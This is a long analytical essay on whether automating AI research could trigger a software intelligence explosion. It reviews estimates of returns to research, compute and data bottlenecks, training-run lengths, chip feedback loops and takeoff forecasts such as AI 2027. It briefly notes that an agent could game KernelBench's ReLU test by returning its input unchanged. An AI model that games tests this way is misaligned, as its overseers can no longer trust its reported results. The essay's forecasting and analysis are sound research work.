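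Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. In the Jones model, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency (A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort. If that rate is steady, λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A, so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If software efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, r would be 1.5.

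### Estimates from past progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They compared how fast efficiency doubled in different fields with how fast research inputs grew, and estimated r at between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

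Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI in their Epoch AI essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by the number of different authors who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated a lower value for computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli collects most of these figures.

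| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central values are above 1, but language models are the only subfield for which Ho and Whitfill's entire 90% interval is above 1. The evidence therefore favours acceleration after full automation but does not rule out that progress would slow instead.

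To illustrate such values, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the one before. A recent estimate is that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

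The result assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress, and it can't hold for long. If the doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, only two months after progress had become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that real constraints make this impossible. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year. In addition, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

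The averaged λ is also suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of discovery, but people working in parallel usually get in each other's way. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, progress would take almost two years to become ten times as fast, instead of a year and a half. Two studies with the same r could therefore predict quite different speeds.

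The illustration is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over the last research tasks. Such a jump could matter a lot even if r is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that r is 0.7, and full automation immediately makes progress 20 times as fast. Progress would then slow, but software efficiency would double about 14 times before the pace fell back to today's. Those doublings would take less than two years, compared with more than five at today's pace.

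Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover, and some improvements attributed to software may have worked only because researchers had more computing power. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out progress after the initial training, such as better post-training and better tools for agents. They may also undervalue capability, because many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one. Counting authors could bias the result either way, depending on whether neighbouring fields that contributed to the progress grew faster or slower than the field itself.

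Returns to AI research may also diminish faster than returns to human research. Cunningham and Manish Shetty have compared AI research to picking apples, where an AI system can reach only those below a certain height. Once it has picked them, running more copies of the same system achieves little, and reaching higher apples takes a more capable system. Fable 5's speedrun shows a similar pattern, with progress slowing sharply after the first day.

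### A threshold for today's AI

The condition that r exceed 1 applies after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already good enough at research to sustain an acceleration, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three terms:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

The return to research is r. The second term is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. Chan and colleagues assume that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. This is equivalent to setting the product of the second and third terms to 1, so the only remaining condition is that r exceed 1.

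Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research. They take one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort has also tripled each year, since staff and experimental compute at the leading companies have each grown about that fast.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across many models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute increases by a factor of 2.72 (e), or by 4.5 points when it doubles. They assume that doubling an algorithm's efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model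 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Multiplying the three terms then gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so each 1% gain in efficiency would bring only about 0.6% more research effort. That is too little to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

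The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and human labour is only one input to research, so making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple total effort. If we use METR's survey range of 1.4 to 2 times instead, the product is between about 0.14 and 0.28.

The return to research is also partly a guess, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so its research effort may have been growing much faster than the assumed tripling. If so, the return is below 1, unless efficiency has also been improving faster than the older data show.

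Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times for the whole development process. The higher figure is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research effort tripled each year, these rates would imply returns of 0.37 and 2.1. With a return of 2.1, or even Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the fourfold uplift would raise the product slightly above 1. The conclusion that today's AI falls short therefore depends on a return close to 1 as well as on the survey.

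The value of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it depends on better algorithms helping as much as more compute at every scale. There is evidence that algorithms have improved more for very large models than for small ones.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. In October, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold speed-up, twice their earlier figure for Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. Those reports are weak evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

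A second way to estimate the middle term, without surveys, is to compare one better AI researcher with several ordinary ones. Older research on trading training compute for running compute implies that one extra point on the index is worth 16 to 35% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues express this as an elasticity of 0.15 to 0.3 and multiply it by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. At the top of that range, a company would pass the threshold once this share exceeded about half. At the bottom, the product would be just below 1 even if the company spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers. No company has published this share.

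### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

The models discussed so far combine all software progress into one number, which makes quantity and quality interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks, so it determines how large an AI workforce the company can run on its chips.

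Progress keeps accelerating only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company has ever more AI workers for the same tasks, and the tasks that only people can do limit its research. If only capability improves, an AI workforce of fixed size has to cover more and more tasks, and it can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress. The efficiency return is the number of times the effective AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the human ceiling, the most research a company could do with unlimited AI labour, doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates.

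He measures efficiency by combining four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. He gives half the weight to the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and splits the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency. Together they imply that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in doublings, is 1.07.

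The estimates behind the combined figure differ widely. The price data alone would have given Tadepalli an efficiency return of 1.36. One of the training estimates, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would alone have given about 0.1.

For capability, he needs to know how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking, which nobody has measured directly. He estimates it from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. At this rate, software alone roughly doubles the time horizon in about ten months, which is also how long research effort takes to double.

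He then looks at how working time is distributed between short and long tasks. In METR's task set, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, shrinking the human-only tasks by this much raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold. That is about three and a half doublings, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

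The 60% estimate is fragile. It relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent the work of an AI company. When Tadepalli includes tasks that took more than one hour, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would then be about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

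To show the effect of all these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs.

| | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of the simulations | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

The median capability return is well below the baseline because Tadepalli's baseline values for task lengths and substitution between tasks are both in the upper part of the ranges he considers plausible. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves out experimental compute.

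He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier limit, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. In 37% of them, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, while the reverse happened in 7%. At the baseline, reducing the efficiency return by less than 7% would be enough to prevent a lasting acceleration.

### Why full automation doesn't settle the question

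In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always require people, yet progress can still accelerate. At his baseline, each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human-only share of tasks to about two fifths of its previous size, for example from 10% to 4% and then to 1.6%. With each doubling, the ceiling these tasks place on progress rises about elevenfold while the effective AI workforce doubles, so the tasks become less of a constraint.

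Under his assumptions about substitution, the human-only share would have to shrink by at least 24% with each doubling of research effort. If it shrank by only 10%, the ceiling would rise by about 31%, and the human tasks would slow research down however many AI workers the company had. How fast AI takes over the remaining tasks therefore matters more for acceleration than whether it ever takes over all of them.

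Full automation would remove the limit that human labor places on research, but if r were below 1, progress would still fade after the initial jump in speed. Tadepalli's model can't describe what happens after full automation, because it always leaves some work for people. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would treat this as an efficiency gain on that task, so it doesn't separately model an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

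### Why the studies differ

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the researchers address different questions. Chan and colleagues use values of r that apply once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI contributes now. Today's AI could fall short of the threshold even if fully automated research would pass it. Tadepalli instead asks what would happen if AI kept taking over tasks at its recent pace.

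The studies also count different things as research effort. Ho and Whitfill count authors, and Tadepalli counts company staff. Cunningham and colleagues would use an average of staff, experimental compute and the computing power that runs AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of spending. Counting both staff and experimental compute would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.8, because computing power has grown faster than staff. The central estimate is so close to 1 that a reasonable choice of definition can determine whether it falls above or below 1.

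The largest source of disagreement is how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations accelerated in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% did in the fifth with the fastest. Cunningham and colleagues also list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

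Better data would have to cover both training and running AI. Existing estimates of r mostly use training efficiency, because researchers have more data on it, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends directly on running efficiency. Outsiders know little about how much computing power has been used to train models since 2024. Prices for running AI are also hard to interpret, because they reflect cheaper chips and business decisions as well as better software. For a given level of performance, these prices have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 9 to 900 per year, while Tadepalli's main estimate is based on software improving by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

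AI companies could supply much better figures by publishing how much computing power successive models need, in training and in use, to reach the same scores. They would also have to report research effort over the same period. If efficiency started improving twice as fast after a company had quadrupled its effective workforce, each gain might be taking more work than before. Tadepalli's own ratio uses data from different periods, since his staff data begin in late 2022 and his main data on running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025.

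## Compute, data and waiting time as limits

Most of the calculations in the last section count only labour as research effort. Researchers also need chips for experiments, data for training, and time for training runs to finish. Any of these could stop the feedback loop even if AI systems did all the research, so a return to research effort (r) above 1 is not enough to establish premise 4.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

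Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. It adds 900 AI researchers but no chips for experiments. If nobody can make progress without a weekly experiment, the company learns no more than before, and researchers and chips are perfect complements. If the AI researchers can design smaller tests, stop bad runs early or find improvements by reasoning, they make up for some of the missing chips, and researchers and chips are partial substitutes. AI researchers also need chips to run, so if the company's total stock is fixed, they may leave fewer for experiments.

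Economists often describe such cases with this formula:

pace of progress = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

K is experimental compute and L is labour, both set to 1 today. α is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and compute rather than between tasks. As before, a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on the pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates such ceilings with equal weights on the two inputs. The table extends the calculation to smaller workforces.

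| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

Whether the elasticity is 0.71 or 1 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but it makes a sixfold difference with a thousand times the labour, which is roughly the ratio of AI to human researchers discussed earlier.

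Estimates from other parts of the economy correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven acceleration would end early. Forethought replies that such estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster. It also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. The first objection is strong, but it is also a reason to distrust any figure for a thousandfold increase, including Forethought's.

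The ceilings also depend heavily on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling is 5.7 with equal weights but 56 if compute has a weight of 20%. Spending is a rough guide to the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds counts as compute, the ceiling is 2.8.

### Two answers from the same data

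In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company should buy many more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to wages.

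By this test, labour and compute are strong substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose about sixfold.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute differently, as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute.

Here x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

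The answers differ because they depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chips became cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more computing power per researcher, which looks like substitution of computing power for labor. But training runs grew so much that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

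If the elasticity is above 1, fully automated research accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If it is below 1, extra AI labour eventually stops helping. Progress could then keep accelerating only if existing knowledge made new ideas so much easier to find that even a constant human workforce would have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r has to exceed 1 / (1 − α) for research to accelerate. With equal weights that threshold is 2, above all the central estimates of r in the last section.

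The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of research. That limit would be mild in practice, because with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

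Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the remaining 90% or so went to other work. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. A run in the middle of both ranges would cost about $400 million.

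The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. But two Chinese companies show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the companies' stock market filings to estimate that final runs took 12.3% of such spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

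The other 90% at OpenAI included generating training data and training models that the company never released, as well as experiments. The estimate still makes Whitfill and Wu's ratio doubtful. They assume three dollars of training for each dollar of research, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply nine dollars of other work for each dollar of final training. The two studies separate research from training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

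Spending shares alone don't show whether experiments are a bottleneck, since a company might run many of them as a convenient substitute for careful thought. But they do show that cancelling final training runs and using the chips for research would do little to relieve a bottleneck. If OpenAI had done this with every final run in 2024, it would have had only about a ninth more research compute.

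### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time and in combination. The innovations they tested made training less than 10 times as efficient. They estimate that other innovations in the literature add less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100.

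Two changes seem to explain most of the difference. The first was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The second was a correction to the balance between model size and training data. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest error level, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352 and the better balance for a factor of 3.7, out of a total factor of 3,360 that they could explain. This is a very long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

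If future improvements follow this pattern, a company with a fixed stock of chips would miss many of them. Forecasters usually assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or A × T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds nothing. Past that point, better algorithms would not help until the company had more chips.

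Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If the stock of chips were fixed, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university labs already do with small budgets. A leading company's stock is also large, so the company would keep the gains that already work at its present scale and miss only those that require even larger runs.

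### Ways around a shortage of experiments

AI researchers could try to learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues say that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible, and cite two studies of how error falls as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues use the same two studies to show what can go wrong. Kaplan and co-workers (2020) recommended too little training data, partly because their models were so small, and Hoffmann and co-workers (2022) corrected the mistake. Small runs can be informative, but their conclusions still need checking at larger scale, as Moonshot AI discovered with Muon.

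In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small runs does not change the condition for acceleration. If AI researchers find a way to learn the same things from experiments a tenth of the size, they can run ten times as many, but the gain happens only once. To repeat it, they have to shrink the experiments tenfold again.

If training efficiency doubles, a company can also test twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. But it will probably use the more efficient algorithms in its largest run too. If a useful test takes a fixed share of that run's compute, such as 1%, it will still need as many chips as before. Chan and colleagues make this point about Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which efficiency gains cancel out.

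Forethought argues from history that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against perfect complements, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the measured progress to the growth of the training runs themselves, which weakens the evidence.

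Choosing better experiments could speed up progress even without more chips. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six, though the sample is small. Just having more ideas to choose from would help less. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas is on average only about twice as far above the mean as the best of 10. Larger gains would require researchers who produce better ideas.

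METR found a similar limit on the NanoGPT speedrun. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers continued to bring gains, at about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

The remaining way around the compute limit is progress that needs few large experiments, such as better agent software, post-training or faster kernels. Forethought points out that AI researchers need only one route to better AI that a compute shortage doesn't block. To sustain an acceleration, though, that route would have to keep producing gains, and the hardware limits how fast kernels, for example, can get. Forethought's overall estimate is cautious, giving a 10 to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year with no new hardware.

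### Data from checkable work

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Human demonstrations can supply some of the missing data, but people may struggle to demonstrate skills that no person has.

In coding and mathematics, models can produce much of their own training signal. In coding, for example, the model writes many solutions to a problem, a computer runs them against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct solutions. Nobody has to write the answers, so the supply of training data depends mainly on computing power and the number of good problems. AI research partly fits this pattern because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure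 the result.

The method fails where checking is slow or unreliable. If a model proposes a drug, finding out whether the drug works may require experiments on cells, animals and people. The results are noisy, and faster chips do not make cells grow faster. Tests can also reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent trained on KernelBench's original test for ReLU could have learned to return its input unchanged. Slow checking is also a problem for research taste, because nobody has a quick test of whether a research direction was worth choosing.

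How far data will limit automated research depends partly on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the blogger Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Removing poor text from a training set seems to bring a one-time gain, but AI systems could help build new practice problems and environments for models to attempt them in. Other researchers argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

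### The length of a training run

Even with enough chips and data, researchers have to wait for a model to finish training before it can help them build the next one. Frontier runs can take three months or more. More chips shorten the wait only up to a point, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) notes that, by Amdahl's law, such serial work sets a hard limit on the speedup from parallel computing.

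If a company spends three months on research and then three months on training for each generation of models, it produces two generations a year. If automation reduced the research time to zero, the company would still produce only four. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. With three-month training runs, only six generations would fit into that time.

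This limits the number of model generations, but not how much each one improves. A large AI workforce could do years of research during one run and apply it all to the next model. But the workforce would not benefit from the new model until it was ready, so the feedback would come in steps.

Companies could also choose shorter runs. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a run longer than 14 to 15 months would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. In a simplified version of this argument, efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, and a run keeps the algorithms and chips it started with. A run of length L that has to end on a fixed date achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

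L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. If efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1 and the best length is about 11 months. If progress is ten times as fast, the best length is just over a month. An acceleration would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their runs. On the same chips, a one-month run has a third of the compute of a three-month run, so it produces a better model only if efficiency has more than tripled.

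Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimated the economic limit on the length of a training run at about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027.

Repeated post-training could relax the cap further. If updating an existing model took two weeks, a company could make 26 updates a year, including six during a single three-month training run. Each update could immediately improve the AI researchers. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI has already released a flagship model, GPT-5, whose final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far a company can improve the same model through repeated post-training.

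### Why feedback through chips is slower

AI could also ease a compute shortage by helping to supply more compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots help to build more chips and the factories that make them.

AlphaEvolve's results at Google show the difference in speed between the first two loops. Google could use the faster kernel in training as soon as engineers had checked it, but it could use the simplified circuit only in a new generation of chips. Engineers have to test the finished chip design, and a factory has to make the chips before they can be installed in data centres. If this took two years, a company could meanwhile complete eight three-month training runs or about 50 two-week updates.

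The benefit also spreads slowly through a company's stock of chips. Suppose the company doubles its number of chips in a year, and all the new ones are twice as fast as the old. At the end of the year it has 1.5 times, rather than twice, the computing power it would have had with the old design, because half its chips are still old.

Expanding production takes longer still, because companies have to build factories and data centres and connect them to enough electricity. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between ordering it and using it. The first trillion-dollar stock of chips would arrive around 2030 on the 2025 trend, but around 2035 with these delays. Faster AI research does little to reduce local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of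 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

A slower loop can still matter a great deal, because it removes the limit that a fixed stock of chips places on the software loop. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces explosive growth even though some tasks remain hard to automate. A weaker form of this feedback already exists, since better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, a lab can run more of them only if its research budget grows faster than the runs do.

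## How fast and how broadly capabilities would grow

Even if automated research got past the limits on chips, data and waiting time, its direct product would be better algorithms. Premise 5 is that better algorithms soon make AI good at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues show how this step could fail. They distinguish narrow capability, the skills an AI system needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, the skills that raise economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy grew at its usual pace.

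### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and software. AI systems might then solve old mathematical puzzles and help discover new materials through computational chemistry, but make little progress in messier fields. A company could have by far the best algorithms in the world and still be unable to replace a good sales manager, because a sales manager's results take months to appear and depend on other people.

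In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.6 Sol trained a model that was better than the official version at function calling but far worse at creative writing, which is a small example of uneven progress.

The broad outcome could start the same way. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system, used only to raise benchmark scores, that finds an algorithm able to learn from very few examples and update a model's weights during use. An AI system with this algorithm could learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does. The gains would then reach fields that have no benchmark.

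Which outcome follows depends on how much of each gain in efficiency carries over to other work:

growth of broad capability = growth of algorithmic efficiency × pass-through.

The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If efficiency grows by 10% a month and the pass-through is 0.5, broad capability grows by 5% a month. If research accelerates until efficiency grows by 20% a month, but the pass-through drops to 0.2, broad capability grows by only 4% a month, which is slower than before research accelerated.

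Broad capability accelerates only if efficiency growth speeds up faster than the pass-through falls. In the illustration by Chan and colleagues described earlier, each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow 1.31 times as fast. Even with feedback this strong, growth in broad capability would slow if the pass-through fell by more than 24% per doubling (1 − 1/1.31).

Nobody has measured the pass-through for the whole economy. It looks stable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen by about the same amount with each doubling of training compute over many orders of magnitude. But the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so this trend is better evidence about narrow capabilities than broad ones.

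Revenue is a more direct sign of usefulness. In an August 2026 update to its forecasts, AI Futures Project reports that the leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or roughly a year's progress. Some of that growth is concentrated in coding, however. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

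Customers outside the AI industry report much less change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms can be slow to adopt a useful tool, so the survey may understate what AI could already do for them.

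Slow adoption would also matter after a takeoff. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. Clark expects the same difficulty wherever fast digital work depends on slow physical processes, such as drug trials. A company could therefore have broadly capable AI for some time before the effects appeared in economic statistics.

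### Three models of takeoff

Takeoff models estimate the time from automated research to superintelligence. AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent system as one that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

The best-known scenario of a short takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). By mid-2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has automated most of its research and reached a progress multiplier of 10, meaning progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. The superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence all arrive within months of each other that year. Eli Lifland, a coauthor, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also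 said that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

To model the scenario's takeoff, the forecasters estimated how long today's human researchers would need on their own for each step between two milestones, then divided that time by a multiplier for how much AI sped up the work. A step that would take people ten years takes six months at an average multiplier of 20. The multiplier grew as AI improved, and AI Futures Project later calculated that each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

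The forecasters worked backwards to that ratio, r, from little more than their own guess about how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A different guess would have changed the forecast speed of everything after that step.

The successor, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, starts from the automated coder. Faster coding helps little once a shortage of chips holds up experiments, so the fastest takeoffs in the model usually depend on AI systems improving their research taste, which means choosing better experiments and learning more from each one.

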